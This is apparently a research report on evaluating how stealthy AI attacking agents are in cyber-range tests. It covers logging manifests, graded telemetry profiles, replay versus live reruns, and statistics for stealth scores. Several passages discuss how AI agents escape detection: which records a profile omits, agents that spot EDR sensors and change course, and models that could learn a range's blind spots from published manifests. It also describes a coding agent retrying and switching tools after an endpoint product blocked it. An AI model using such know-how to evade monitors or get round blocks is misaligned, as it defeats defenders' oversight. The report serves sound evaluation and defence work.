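Suppose the agent took 40 actions on this server. Four of the ten actions before the change at 10:42 raised alerts. Three of the 30 after it did, and those three alerts all came from the EDR product. The action-level stealth score for the server is 0.60 before the change, 0.90 after it and 0.825 overall. None of these figures measures the agent's stealth over a full run under the intended profile. Even the 0.60 covers only the start of the attack, when the agent may have behaved differently than it did later.

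The evaluators should exclude the run from the main results and repeat it with the correct policy. They should decide in advance which differences invalidate a run and publish how many runs they excluded, so that they don't discard only the inconvenient ones.

If the attacking agent itself turned off the auditing, testers should keep the run and report the change separately. The change would be part of the behaviour they set out to measure, and excluding the run could hide one of the test's most important findings. The starting configuration would still be valid. A change made by an AI defender also belongs in the results if the test allows the defender to alter settings.

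### What hashes and manifests cannot do

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. If evaluators publish the hash of an audit policy export with their results, someone who later receives the file can recalculate the hash and confirm that the file is the same one. This also prevents the evaluators from quietly replacing the file.

A reader cannot reconstruct the settings from a hash alone. For example, "Sysmon rules: 41c9...0b" does not show whether Sysmon recorded network connections. A report that publishes hashes without the files or a description of their contents therefore discloses almost nothing about its logging.

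Two servers with identical settings can also produce different hashes for trivial reasons, such as an export that contains the machine's name or the time. Evaluators should remove such details before comparing files, and keep the original export.

The vendor of a cloud service can change its detection models or automatic response without changing anything the customer can export. In Prinos and Brush's tests, Defender's automatic containment varied greatly even between runs with the same settings. A manifest records the date of such a test and the versions the evaluators could see, but even a complete manifest does not guarantee that another team could repeat the result a month later. Evaluators should keep the original telemetry and alerts so that others can at least recheck the analysis.

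### Three ways to publish a manifest

Evaluators could publish every file, publish a summary and show the complete files to vetted reviewers, or publish only a summary. None of the sources compares these policies directly, so the arguments below draw on the evidence on testing and disclosure.

#### Full publication

Full publication lets anyone look for mistakes, including people the evaluators would not have thought to ask. AISI's own review missed Zero Energy's misconfigured router. An outside reader with the complete exports might catch a similar mistake in the logging, such as one server with process auditing turned off. Other teams could also rebuild the logging and test a new agent without asking permission.

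Palmer and Chen come close to this policy. Their published range file names the operating system template and pins the monitoring agent to version 9.2.1, and Elastic's detection rules are public. The file does not contain the endpoint policy. Each machine receives that policy from Elastic's cloud service by presenting an enrolment token, so another team would also need an export of it.

#### A public summary with restricted files

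Most readers need only a summary to understand a stealth score, with details such as whether the network recorded command lines and whether the EDR product could block attacks. Restricting the complete files, including every filter rule, to reviewers allows an independent check and keeps the range usable for future tests.

The weak point of restricting access is that evaluators could pick friendly reviewers or refuse access to critics. Evaluators should therefore publish the conditions for access and let reviewers publish their conclusions, including any disagreements. The public report should include the hashes of the restricted files so that reviewers can confirm they received the right ones.

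#### A summary only

Some test networks copy the defences of a real company or government department. If publication required complete files, that organisation might refuse to host the test or to publish any results. A good summary of the configuration is quick to write and much better than no disclosure. Garside's article omits Elastic's full policy files but discloses that memory threat detection was off, which is the most important fact for interpreting any detection results.

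However, readers have to trust the evaluators, who may not know that their settings failed to apply. A vague summary can also omit important details. For example, AVLab's summary made it unclear how much telemetry AVLab had set Elastic's product to collect.

### Objections to disclosure

#### Helping attackers

Attackers could use a detailed manifest to learn which activity a network does not record. This risk is small for a range built from public parts and used only for testing. Microsoft links to two widely used public Sysmon configurations, so publishing a test that used one of them would reveal little new.

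If the test range copies a real network, evaluators should restrict access to the configuration files. If the manifest and results together expose a weakness in a product that many organisations use, evaluators should tell the vendor and allow time for a fix before publishing the details.

In either case, evaluators should keep secrets out of the manifest. Elastic's team stored passwords and access keys for the military exercise in a separate vault, and Palmer and Chen's range file uses placeholders for the tokens. Raw telemetry needs more care than settings, because recorded command lines can contain passwords.

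#### Training future models on the range

If developers train a model on text that includes a range's manifest, the model may learn which actions that range does not record. The model's stealth score could then rise on that range without rising on others. This is a strong reason not to publish the complete files for a range that evaluators plan to reuse.

Evaluators could reasonably delay full disclosure by publishing the summary and hashes with the results, then releasing the complete files when they retire the range. They could also keep an unpublished version of the range with different settings and compare a new model's scores on the two. A much higher score on the published version would suggest that the model had learned about it, provided earlier models scored about the same on both. Asking developers to leave the files out of training data may help, but evaluators cannot rely on every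 developer to comply.

#### Vendor licence terms

Some software licences restrict publishing test results or the vendor's detection content. Evaluators should read the licence before choosing a product and ask the vendor for written permission if the terms are unclear. If the vendor will not let them name the product or describe its settings, a different product may be a better choice.

A licence that protects the vendor's detection content can still allow evaluators to describe their own choices. They can report the content's version number without reproducing the content. Prinos and Brush published which protections each AI defender selected in Defender, and the mode it chose, in each round. This detail is enough to interpret many results, although its publication does not show what every vendor's licence permits.

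#### Cost

Exporting settings takes little time once the evaluators have written a script. Elastic's team managed more than 400 monitoring policies for the military exercise as code, so much of the description already existed in files. Prinos and Brush ran experiments that could take up to four hours each, and they introduced their automated checks partly to avoid wasting that time. An AI intrusion test can run much longer, so a short check before each run is worthwhile.

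Removing secrets, writing a clear summary and answering reviewers' questions will probably take more work than exporting the settings. Small teams could start by publishing only the summary and saving the complete files privately, so that they can publish them later. The settings have to be exported while the network still exists.

### Choosing a policy

For a range that evaluators will use again, the best default is to publish a summary and restrict the full files to reviewers. This lets outsiders check the configuration without giving all of it to future models. Full publication is better for a retired range, or for one built entirely from public software and rules. If the network's owner or a vendor will not let reviewers see the files, evaluators should publish only a summary and say why.

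Under any of these policies, the public summary should cover every field in the manifest in plain words. It should also state in how many runs the before-and-after checks found a difference, and in how many an expected test record did not arrive.

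## Designing reruns across graded logging levels

A configuration manifest describes the logging in one test. To measure how much a stealth score depends on that logging, evaluators must score the same agent under several telemetry profiles, using either live reruns or replay. In a live rerun, they change the network's logging and run the agent again. In a replay, they run the agent once with everything recorded, remove the records that a less detailed profile would not have kept, and run the detection rules again. Replay takes much less work, but it can give wrong answers when different logging could have changed what the agent did.

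### Four telemetry profiles

The four profiles in the table are a proposal that draws on guidance from Microsoft and the American and Australian governments. No published standard defines a set of profiles for this purpose.

| Profile | Windows machines | Linux machines | Other sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Settings after a clean install of a stated build | Settings after a clean install of a stated distribution | None |
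| Baseline | Microsoft's baseline audit settings | Default, plus logins, use of administrator rights and changes to security settings | None |
| Detailed | Baseline, plus command lines, PowerShell script text and Sysmon | Baseline, plus the commands that users run | EDR in detect-only mode |
| Full | Detailed, plus Microsoft's stronger audit settings, PowerShell module logging and access to important files | Detailed, plus access to important files | EDR in detect-only mode, network traffic, and sign-ins to identity services |

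Each profile has to record everything the one before it records, because replay can only remove records. Evaluators could easily break this rule when building the Baseline profile. Microsoft's table gives a default, a baseline and a stronger value for each audit setting, and a blank means Microsoft makes no recommendation. Group Policy clears existing audit settings before applying new ones, so a policy containing only the recommended settings could turn off something Windows logs by default. The Baseline policy should list every setting, with the default value wherever Microsoft's entry is blank.

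The baseline level logs successful credential checks in addition to the default events, and the stronger level also logs failed ones. Microsoft doesn't recommend audit settings for files, shared folders or the Windows registry at any level, so evaluators who want those records in the Full profile have to choose the settings themselves.

JeNaye points out that Microsoft does not explain how it developed the levels or what they are best suited for. Microsoft presents the baseline as a starting point for ordinary business computers that are not known to be under successful attack, whereas a test network will be under attack by design. The Baseline profile is therefore best read as a plausible example of an ordinary company's logging, not as the level that a well-defended network should have.

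*Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate* (Sommestad, 2026) describes a logging setup that evaluators can use as a model for the richer profiles. It covers a fictional network of 37 machines on a cyber range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, and combines Windows event logs, Sysmon, Linux Audit and a network sensor. The designers based it partly on the Swedish Armed Forces' log policy and partly on a widely used public Sysmon configuration.

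### The status of the government baselines

The US government once had a ready-made scale of logging levels. Memorandum M-21-31, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), set four tiers for federal agencies, from EL0 (not effective) to EL3 (advanced).

The EL tiers do not match the four profiles. EL1 already requires logs of Windows process creation, command lines and PowerShell commands, along with firewall and network-flow logs. EL2 adds EDR records, the text of PowerShell scripts and 72 hours of complete network traffic. An agency at EL1 could therefore have more network telemetry than the Detailed profile but no EDR records. Several log types that EL3 adds, such as mainframe logs, would rarely matter in a test on a small Windows network.

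The tiers are also no longer in force. Vought (2026), who directs the White House budget office, rescinded M-21-31 on 22 May 2026 in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*. He explained that some of M-21-31's requirements, such as storing vast quantities of log data without a clear use, had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) describes the replacement as a more risk-based approach, in which each agency submits its own updated logging plan.

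The replacement has five levels, numbered 0 to 4, which mostly measure coverage and retention. An agency must be able to search and retrieve the required logs for at least 50% of the hardware and software in a system's inventory at Level 1, and at least 90% at Level 3. The memorandum lists what the logs must help analysts establish, such as which account performed an operation, but leaves much of the choice of logs to each agency's plan. Two agencies at Level 3 could therefore record different events, so the level alone cannot define a telemetry profile. Evaluators can still use EL2 as a fixed list of log types if they state that the government has withdrawn it.

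The new levels show that a profile listing only settings is incomplete, because some machines may have no sensor. In Sommestad's network, the attacker always started from a machine without a monitoring agent. Evaluators should cover the same machines under all four profiles, except where a profile deliberately adds sensors.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published technical guidance for the new policy in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA also encourages critical infrastructure operators and other government organisations to use the guidance as a benchmark. Vought requires a review at least once a year, so a test report that cites the guidance should give the version's date.

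Australia's cyber agency led a separate guide to event logging, issued jointly with CISA, the FBI and the US National Security Agency in August 2024. It recommends central collection, structured log formats, secure storage and timely delivery, according to CyberMaterial's *CISA releases new guide on event logging* (2024), but these are principles rather than specific settings. A companion document, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, details which logs to collect first from EDR products, Windows, Linux, cloud services and network devices. That breadth makes it a good starting point for the Full profile, and it is unaffected by Vought's memorandum, which rescinded only the American tiers.

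### Built-in Sysmon and the meaning of "default"

The Default profile still contains no Sysmon records, because the built-in edition is off until someone enables it. Administrators can now move to the Detailed profile more easily, because they no longer need to install separate software. If many do, the Default profile will represent real networks less accurately.

Evaluators should write "default settings, Sysmon off", because some readers will assume that software included with Windows is running. They should also give the exact Windows build, because defaults change between versions, as the default for failed logons did.

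### Running the agent again under each profile

A live rerun measures everything that a change in logging does, including any change in the agent's behaviour. Evaluators could proceed as follows:

1. Freeze the four profiles, the detection rules and the definition of detection.
2. Draw up a random order for the runs.
3. Restore every machine from the same snapshot (a saved copy of its state), apply the profile and let the network settle.
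4. Export the effective configuration and carry out the harmless test events.
5. Start the simulated users and then the agent, with the same instructions and the same limits on time and spending in every run.
6. Wait for delayed alerts, then save the telemetry, the alerts, the agent's transcript and a second export of the configuration.

Sommestad's experiments comparing automated defenders show that a range can repeat much of this routine automatically. The range completed eight two-hour runs a day, starting one every three hours. Each run began half an hour after the range had returned to the same snapshot. The attacking tool kept its own log outside the defender's data, and the published dataset contains both sides' records.

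The dataset also marks runs affected by known faults. In one fault, a defender that blocked a machine's traffic also stopped the machine from sending alerts. An evaluator who missed this would wrongly count the attacker's later actions on that machine as undetected.

Changing profiles by hand on dozens of machines would risk mistakes. In Palmer and Chen's range file, each machine's enrolment token determines its monitoring policy. Evaluators could write one policy for each profile and change only the tokens between runs. A separate script could set the Windows audit policy and the Linux audit rules. Palmer and Chen also install the sensor on the attacker's machine. Its records independently show what the attacker did, but evaluators should leave them out of the stealth score because real defenders would not have them.

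The weakness of live reruns is that an agent may take a different route each time, so evaluators need repeated runs under every profile.

### Replaying one fully logged run

Replay avoids this problem because every profile sees the same actions. The steps are:

1. Run the agent under the Full profile, with nothing on the network able to block it or respond to it.
2. Store every record in its original form, before the SIEM filters or converts it.
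3. Write a filter for each poorer profile that keeps only what that profile would have recorded.
4. Apply each filter to a fresh copy of the records.
5. Run the same detection rules over each copy, with the records in their original order and with their original times.
6. Match the alerts to the agent's actions and calculate the scores.

The filter has to remove details within records as well as whole records. Suppose the agent starts a program on a server. Under the Full profile, Windows records event 4688 with the complete command, and Sysmon makes its own record. To reproduce the Baseline profile, the filter deletes the Sysmon record and strips the command from event 4688. A rule that matches the program's name still raises an alert, but one that matches a word in the command does not. To reproduce the Default profile, the filter deletes both records.

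Some defaults are harder to imitate with a filter. PowerShell, for example, logs some suspicious scripts by default, so a filter that deleted every script record would make the Default profile look worse than it is. Evaluators can check their filters by running a short scripted attack live under each profile and comparing the records with the filter's output.

If heavy logging overflows a buffer, the Full profile may lose a record that a lighter profile would have kept, and filtering the Full log cannot recover it. If the sensors report lost events during the Full run, evaluators should repeat the run with more buffer capacity.

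Running detection tools over old logs is an established practice. Young required agencies to be able to replay their original logs, and Vought's definition of "retrievable" logs includes data that analysts can replay from long-term storage. Reruns across graded logging levels add the step of removing records first, much as Wang and colleagues did when they tested AI investigators on incomplete logs.

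### When replay gives the wrong answer

Replay assumes the agent would have taken the same actions under every profile. This is reasonable for passive logging, which writes records without changing anything the agent can see or react to, but the assumption fails once the monitoring affects the attack.

#### Sensors that block

Sophos's *When AI agents look like attackers* describes a case from ordinary use in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official Python website. Sophos's endpoint product blocked the command. Over the next ten minutes, the agent tried several variations and then switched to a different Windows tool, which another rule blocked.

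If the product had logged the first command instead of blocking it, the download might have succeeded, leaving the agent no reason to make the later attempts. Deleting the product's records would not recreate that run, because other sensors would still show the attempts that the block prompted. To learn what the agent would have done, evaluators need a live rerun with blocking turned off.

#### Defenders who respond

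Suppose script logging triggers an alert, a defender locks the account the agent is using, and the agent has to find another way forward. Without script logging, the defender might not have locked the account, in which case the rest of the attack would have gone differently. This applies whether the defender is a person, an AI agent or an automatic feature of an EDR product.

#### Agents that notice the sensors

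An agent that lists the programs on a machine may find an EDR product and change its plans. Replay would then produce a Default score for an agent that knew about sensors absent from the Default profile. Evaluators can search the transcripts for signs that the agent looked for or mentioned monitoring. Finding none makes replay more credible, but an agent's written reasoning may omit something that influenced it.

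#### Products that keep their reasons to themselves

Some EDR products base decisions on information that customers cannot export. Prinos and Brush could not see the individual decisions behind Defender's automatic containment. In the cases Sophos examined, one set of its rules blocked programs that AI agents were trying to run, all of which had low reputation scores in the company's worldwide data. Evaluators could not work out from a local log what either product would have done under different settings. Limits on repeated events, such as Defender's hourly limit, leave further gaps that replay cannot fill.

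If an EDR product ran in detect-only mode and the agent did not notice it, evaluators can still use replay to imitate a network without it by deleting all its records and alerts. To test a change in the product's settings, they have to run the agent again.

### Controls for a fair comparison

#### Fixed rules and suited rules

The main comparison should use the same detection rules under every profile. Otherwise, an improvement from better rules could be mistaken for an effect of better logging.

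Using the same detection rules at every logging level also introduces bias. Many of Splunk's detections, for example, would not fire under the Default profile, but a company with only default logs might have written rules that made better use of them. In that case, the fixed rules would exaggerate the benefit of richer logging. They could also understate it if nobody had written rules for the added records. Prinos and Brush cite a 2024 study by Virkud and colleagues, who found that rule sets from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic covered only about 48% to 55% of the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.

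Evaluators should therefore add a separate condition with rules suited to each profile. The rule writers would get the same amount of time for each profile, samples of its normal records and a scripted attack to practise on, but no recordings of the agents under test. If nothing can block or respond, this condition needs no more agent runs, because evaluators can apply both sets of rules to the stored telemetry.

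#### Clean starts and random order

A snapshot restores the machines but not the data an EDR vendor's cloud service holds about them, so evaluators have to reset that data separately before each run.

Even then, a commercial product may behave differently from one day to the next, as Defender did. If all the Default runs took place in the first week and all the Full runs in the second, a change in the product would look like an effect of logging. Evaluators can guard against this by dividing the runs into blocks, each containing every combination of model and profile once, in random order. With two models and four profiles, each block would have eight runs. A change halfway through the experiment would then affect all the conditions about equally.

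Sommestad's experiments used a similar method. Software drew the defenders at random without repeats, and randomly chose whether simulated users were active, which strategy the attacker followed and which machines were missing. But the midnight run always used the defender that did nothing, so differences between that defender and the others could partly be due to the time of day.

#### Benign activity and false alerts

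Richer logging can cause detection rules to flag more harmless activity. If the attacker is the only active user on the network, few of these false alerts will appear, and richer logging will seem to have no drawbacks.

Sommestad measured false alerts by running the network for several two-hour periods with no attacker and no defender, so any sign of an attack had to be false. At each check, the average chance of a false sign was 1.7% for each type of attack step without simulated users and 3.3% with them. The experiments checked for new events every 30 seconds, so these rates would amount to about four false signs of each attack step in a two-hour run without simulated users and about eight with them.

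The simulated users should now include people who work with AI coding agents. Sophos examined a week of Windows telemetry from June 2026 and found that tools such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex triggered rules written to catch attackers. By number of machines affected, rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of blocks and rules against suspicious execution for 28.8%. Among Sophos's silent rules, which record activity without blocking it, rules about evasion accounted for 38.5% and rules about communication with an outside controller for 34.0%.

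Sophos said one of its main examples, an agent automating a web browser, was almost certainly benign. It could not confirm the purpose of a script that another agent had set to run at startup. The percentages are shares of rule hits, so they do not measure how often a coding agent triggers an alert. They also come from one vendor and one week, and Sophos calls the analysis a first pass. Evaluators can use them to choose realistic background activity but not to predict how many false alerts that activity will cause.

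These observations complicate scoring for AI attackers in particular. A rule may fire because an agent retries failed commands or runs unusual ones, and harmless coding agents do both. An alert that looks like a clear detection on a test range without coding agents might therefore be dismissed by an analyst at a company that runs many of them.

Evaluators should count false alerts (those the attacker did not cause) under every profile and report them next to the stealth score. In replay, records of benign activity pass through the same filters as the attacker's, so evaluators can get the false alerts for each profile without extra work. A live test that uses a vendor's rules also needs to keep them at one version, because vendors change their rules in response to false alerts. Sophos, for example, revised a rule that was more than five years old after coding agents began to trigger it.

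### Finding out which setting mattered

The four profiles are ordered by how much they log, and several settings change at each step. If the stealth score drops from Baseline to Detailed, the cause could be the logging of command lines or script text, Sysmon, the EDR product, or some combination of them. Uetz and colleagues had the same difficulty when they changed Sysmon and PowerShell logging together.

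Adding one setting at a time does not fully solve the problem. The table shows two hypothetical cases in which an agent takes 20 actions and evaluators count how many raise an alert.

| Process records | Script text | Alerts if the settings overlap | Alerts if rules need both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 2 | 2 |
| On | Off | 6 | 2 |
| Off | On | 6 | 2 |
| On | On | 6 | 6 |

Suppose the evaluators turn on process records first and script text second. If the settings overlap, the evaluators will attribute all four additional alerts to process records, although script text alone would have produced the same result. If the rules need both kinds of record, the evaluators will attribute all four to script text, although script text alone produces none. To interpret either result, they would need the third row, where only script text is on, but a ladder in this order skips it.

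Replay makes it practical to test every row. Evaluators might choose seven settings that they can turn on or off separately:

- process-creation events with command lines
- credential validation events
- access to important files
- PowerShell script text
- Sysmon
- Linux audit rules
- the network sensor

Each of the seven settings has two states, so there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations. A script can build a filter for each combination and rerun the rules over the same stored records. To measure the effect of Sysmon, evaluators would compare the 64 combinations that include it with the 64 otherwise identical ones that do not. They could also check whether Sysmon helps less when process-creation events are already on.

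The seven settings should be independent. If command-line logging had a separate switch, a quarter of the combinations would have it on with process-creation events off, and these would duplicate the combinations with both off.

Evaluators have to choose a short list in advance, because each additional setting doubles the number of combinations. Prinos and Brush calculate that Defender's baseline settings allow over 10³⁰ combinations, even if each setting has only two states.

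The 128 results all come from the same runs, so one unusual attack can influence every one of them. If evaluators search the results for the combination that detects the agent best, they should confirm it on new runs.

### What each design costs

Comparing two models under four profiles, with ten runs for each pairing, takes 2 × 4 × 10 = 80 runs with live reruns. With replay, it takes only the ten Full runs for each model, or 20 in total. The table's figures are based on $168 and 15.4 hours a run, the medians for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range.

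| Design | Agent runs | Model cost | Run-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay from the Full profile | 20 | $3,360 | 308 |
| Replay, plus live runs under Default | 40 | $6,720 | 616 |
| Live reruns under all four profiles | 80 | $13,440 | 1,232 |
| Live reruns of all 128 combinations | 2,560 | $430,080 | 39,424 |

These figures are illustrative. They leave out staff, servers and software licences, and multiplying a median by the number of runs will underestimate the total if a few runs are very long. The totals also depend on the models chosen. If the second model matched GPT-6 Astra's cost and time on Zero Energy ($429 and 42.6 hours a run), the 80 live runs would cost $23,880 and take 2,320 hours, and replay would cost $5,970 and take 580 hours.

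Time may be a tighter limit than money. On a single range, 1,232 hours of runs would take 51 days, plus 40 hours if the network were left to settle for half an hour before each run. Four copies of the range would reduce the total to about 13 days, but evaluators would have to assign runs to the copies at random in case they differed slightly.

For passive logging, the 40-run design is the most efficient. Evaluators run each model live under the Default and Full profiles, then use replay to predict the Default results from the Full runs. If the predictions match the live results, evaluators have good reason to trust replay for the two profiles in between. If they don't match, either the filter is wrong or the agent behaved differently, and the scripted attack can help show which.

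If the EDR product can block actions or a defender can respond, evaluators need live reruns at every logging level. A team that cannot afford 80 reruns should drop the two middle logging profiles before it reduces the number of runs per profile. Running each model ten times at each of the lowest and highest levels would also take 40 runs and cost $6,720.

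## Measuring and reporting how much the score depends on logging

Suppose evaluators can do 80 live runs, and they test two models under four telemetry profiles, ten times per pairing. This gives them eight detection rates, each from a small sample. They can use these rates to see how far logging changes a score and whether it changes which model looks stealthier, but some of the differences will be due to chance.

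The results below are invented, and applying these statistical methods to stealth scores is a proposal. Researchers developed the less familiar methods to study mathematical models and disputed choices in data analysis.

### Results in which the ranking changes

The table gives the undetected-run rate in each cell (one model under one profile).

| Profile | Model A | Model B | Average of the two |
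|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Detailed | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Full | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| **Average** | **0.45** | **0.60** | **0.525** |
| **Range (highest minus lowest)** | **0.9** | **0.4** | |

Model A looks slightly stealthier under Default, the models tie under Baseline, and model B looks stealthier under the two richer profiles. A laboratory that tested only under Default would publish the opposite ranking from one that tested only under Full.

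The range measures how far a model's score moves between profiles. Model A's fall from nine undetected runs to none is far larger than chance would normally produce. Model B's range is harder to interpret, because the highest and lowest of four noisy rates will differ even if logging has no effect. Its range of 0.4 is not much larger than the average of about 0.3 expected in a test of this size for an agent with a true rate of 0.6 under every profile.

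### What ten runs can establish

Each rate needs an interval that shows how precisely it was measured. The usual textbook formula, the Wald interval, works badly here because it would give model A an interval from 0 to 0 under the Full profile, implying that ten runs had proved the model is always detected. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends the Wilson interval or the Bayesian Jeffreys interval for small samples. The 95% Wilson interval is about 0 to 0.28 for 0 of 10 runs and about 0.17 to 0.69 for 4 of 10.

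Fisher's exact test compares the two models directly. Together they went undetected in 4 of their 20 Full runs, and all 4 were model B's. If the models were equally stealthy, any 4 of the 20 runs would be equally likely to be the undetected ones. There are 4,845 ways to choose 4 runs from 20. All four belong to model B in 210 of them and to model A in another 210. A split this uneven would therefore occur by chance with probability 420/4,845, a two-sided p of about 0.09. This is weak evidence that model B is stealthier under Full, and the p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

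If the same proportions held with 15 runs per model (0 of 15 against 6 of 15), p would be about 0.02. But to establish that the ranking reverses, evaluators also need good evidence that model A is stealthier under Default, where it leads by only one run. If the true rates under Default were 0.9 and 0.8, they would need roughly 200 runs of each model for an 80% chance of a significant result. At the earlier figure of $168 a run, those 400 runs would cost about $67,000.

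The evaluators can therefore conclude that model A's score depends heavily on logging, but they can't conclude which model is stealthier. They should choose their main comparison before the first scored run, because testing all four profiles and reporting only the smallest p-value would give them four chances to find a difference.

### Dividing the variation between profile and model

An analysis of variance divides the differences between the eight rates into parts due to the profile, the model and the interaction between them. The interaction is the extent to which a change of profile affects one model more than the other. The calculation has four steps:

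1. Subtract the overall average, 0.525, from each of the eight rates. Square the differences and add them. The total is 0.675.
2. Replace each rate with the average for its profile (0.85, 0.70, 0.35 or 0.20) and repeat the calculation. The profile part is 0.545.
3. Replace each rate with the average for its model (0.45 or 0.60) and repeat. The model part is 0.045.
4. Subtract both parts from the total. The remaining 0.085 is the interaction.

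Dividing each part by 0.675 gives about 81% for the profile, 7% for the model and 13% for the interaction. These sum to 101% because of rounding. In this test, the choice of logging affected the score much more than the choice of agent did.

The shares apply only to the four chosen profiles. If the evaluators had tested only Baseline and Detailed, the profile's share would have been about 73% and the model's about 13%. Another team that tested more extreme profiles could report a larger profile share for the same two agents.

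They also include sampling noise. Given the observed rates, chance variation between runs would add about 0.055 to the interaction on average, about two thirds of its 0.085, so the apparent interaction could be mostly noise. The profile part would contain about the same amount of noise, but that is only a tenth of its 0.545.

### Replayed runs need a paired analysis

The 80 live runs are separate attempts, so evaluators can treat the cells as independent samples. Replay applies every profile to the same runs, so its results under different profiles are closely related.

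Suppose the evaluators made only the ten Full runs of model B and then replayed them under Default. They might find the same rates as before, 0.4 under Full and 0.8 under Default. Pairing each run with its replay would also give them the information in this table.

| | Undetected under Default | Detected under Default |
|---|---|---|
| **Undetected under Full** | 4 runs | 0 runs |
| **Detected under Full** | 4 runs | 2 runs |

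The paired results show that the extra logging changed the outcome in 4 of 10 runs. In those four, the rules detected the agent only because of records that Default would not have kept. The useful estimate is that share, 0.4, with a Wilson interval of about 0.17 to 0.69. An analyst who mistook the paired results for 20 separate runs would get a Fisher p of about 0.17 and might conclude that the extra logging had no clear effect.

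McNemar's test, a standard choice for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether changes in the two directions are equally common. It makes little sense for comparing Default with Full, because removing records can normally only turn a detected run into an undetected one. A rule that raises an alert when expected records are missing would be an exception. The test is more useful for comparing two profiles that each record something the other lacks, such as one with only Windows logs and one with only a network sensor.

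Ten runs replayed under 128 combinations of settings are still ten attempts by the agent. To calculate a confidence interval, evaluators can use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws ten runs at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score each time. They should keep all the results from each run together when drawing. They should also draw whole runs for an action-level stealth score, because the 40 actions in one run are not independent tests.

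### Sensitivity analysis for many settings

The variance shares are a small example of global sensitivity analysis, which divides the uncertainty in a mathematical model's output among its inputs. For a stealth test, the inputs would be the logging settings and the choice of agent, and the output would be the stealth score.

*Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) splits the variance of an output into shares that add up to 1, with one share for each input alone, one for each pair of inputs, and so on for larger groups. An input's first-order index is the share it contributes alone, and its total index adds the shares from every interaction that involves it. In the invented results, the profile has a first-order index of 0.81 and a total index of 0.93, while the model has 0.07 and 0.19.

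Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, explain an input's first-order index as the fraction by which fixing that input would reduce the variance, on average. Fixing the telemetry profile would remove about 81% of the variance between the eight rates, while fixing the agent would remove about 7%.

These indices are more useful when evaluators have many settings to compare. With seven on-or-off settings and replay, evaluators could calculate both indices for every setting. In the next test, they should carefully control and describe any setting with a high total index. If a setting's total index is close to zero, they could leave it fixed in later tests and spend the effort elsewhere.

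Testers need to vary the logging settings together. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that 42% failed to explore the combinations of inputs properly, often because the researchers had changed one input at a time. Starting with all seven settings off and turning each on by itself would cover only 8 of the 128 combinations and miss any detection rule that needs two kinds of record.

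Sensitivity analysis often requires a lot of computation. According to *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026), a common sampling design needs N(p + 2) evaluations, where p is the number of inputs and N is the number of sampled points. With seven settings, evaluators can calculate the indices from all 128 combinations. With 20 settings, there are more than a million combinations, but a sample with N = 1,000 would need only 22,000 evaluations, which may be practical for replay but not for live runs.

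The indices also cannot account for anything that stayed the same throughout the test, as Saltelli and colleagues warn. For example, if every run used the same detection rules, the results cannot show how much the choice of rules affected the score.

The indices also do not show the direction of an effect. In the earlier example with process records and script text, the indices are the same whether the settings overlap or the rules need both of them. In either case, each setting accounts for a third of the variance and the interaction accounts for the remaining third. An evaluator deciding which logs to turn on would need to see the alert counts.

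### Specification curves and multiverse analysis

Researchers who analyse data face a similar problem when they decide which observations to exclude and how to define their variables, because several choices may be reasonable. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposes reporting the results of every reasonable specification, or complete set of choices. The paper counts a specification as reasonable if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not duplicate another.

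They applied the method to a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names cause more deaths. Five decisions, including which storms to exclude, produced 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 additional deaths. Most estimates were in the direction the original researchers predicted, but only 37 specifications supported the finding at the usual significance level.

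A specification curve orders estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one underneath. Evaluators could plot 128 replayed stealth scores this way, marking which settings were on for each. If Sysmon was on for nearly all of the lowest scores and off for nearly all of the highest, readers would see this at once. Unlike a sensitivity index, the plot shows whether a setting raised or lowered the score.

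For the method's joint test, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the hurricanes many times, recalculated the whole curve each time and compared the real curve with the shuffled ones. Evaluators could shuffle the model labels among runs to test whether two agents differ across all profiles. In the invented live results, model B went undetected in 24 of 40 runs and model A in 18. Shuffling the labels within each profile produces a gap at least that large about 20% of the time.

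This test can miss a real reversal because it compares totals, so a lead under one profile can cancel a lead under another. The developers of specr, a software package for specification curves, say on R-universe that they had been unsure when such joint tests are appropriate.

Multiverse analysis, a closely related method, also repeats an analysis for every reasonable combination of choices. Steegen and colleagues (2016) demonstrated it in *Increasing Transparency* on two studies of fertility, religiosity and political attitudes. The original researchers found a significant effect on religiosity in their first study, but when Steegen and colleagues processed the same data in 120 reasonable ways, only 7 produced one.

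They then looked for the choices responsible. In the second study, many results depended on how the analyst classified women who answered "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe either a single woman or one in a relationship. The remedy was to ask a clearer question. Evaluators could likewise use a multiverse analysis to find which logging settings affect the score most. If most of the variation comes from one setting that a test network copied from an old template, they should find out how real networks configure it.

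Logging differs from these examples in that different stealth scores under two telemetry profiles can both be correct. An agent may be hard to detect on a network with default logging and easy to detect on one that records more, so there is usually no single true score for both profiles to estimate.

### When a simple table is better

For two models and four profiles, the table of eight rates is the best main result. It shows readers the change in ranking, the size of each difference and the score for the profile closest to their own network. The variance shares show none of this, and they would be the same if model A and model B swapped columns.

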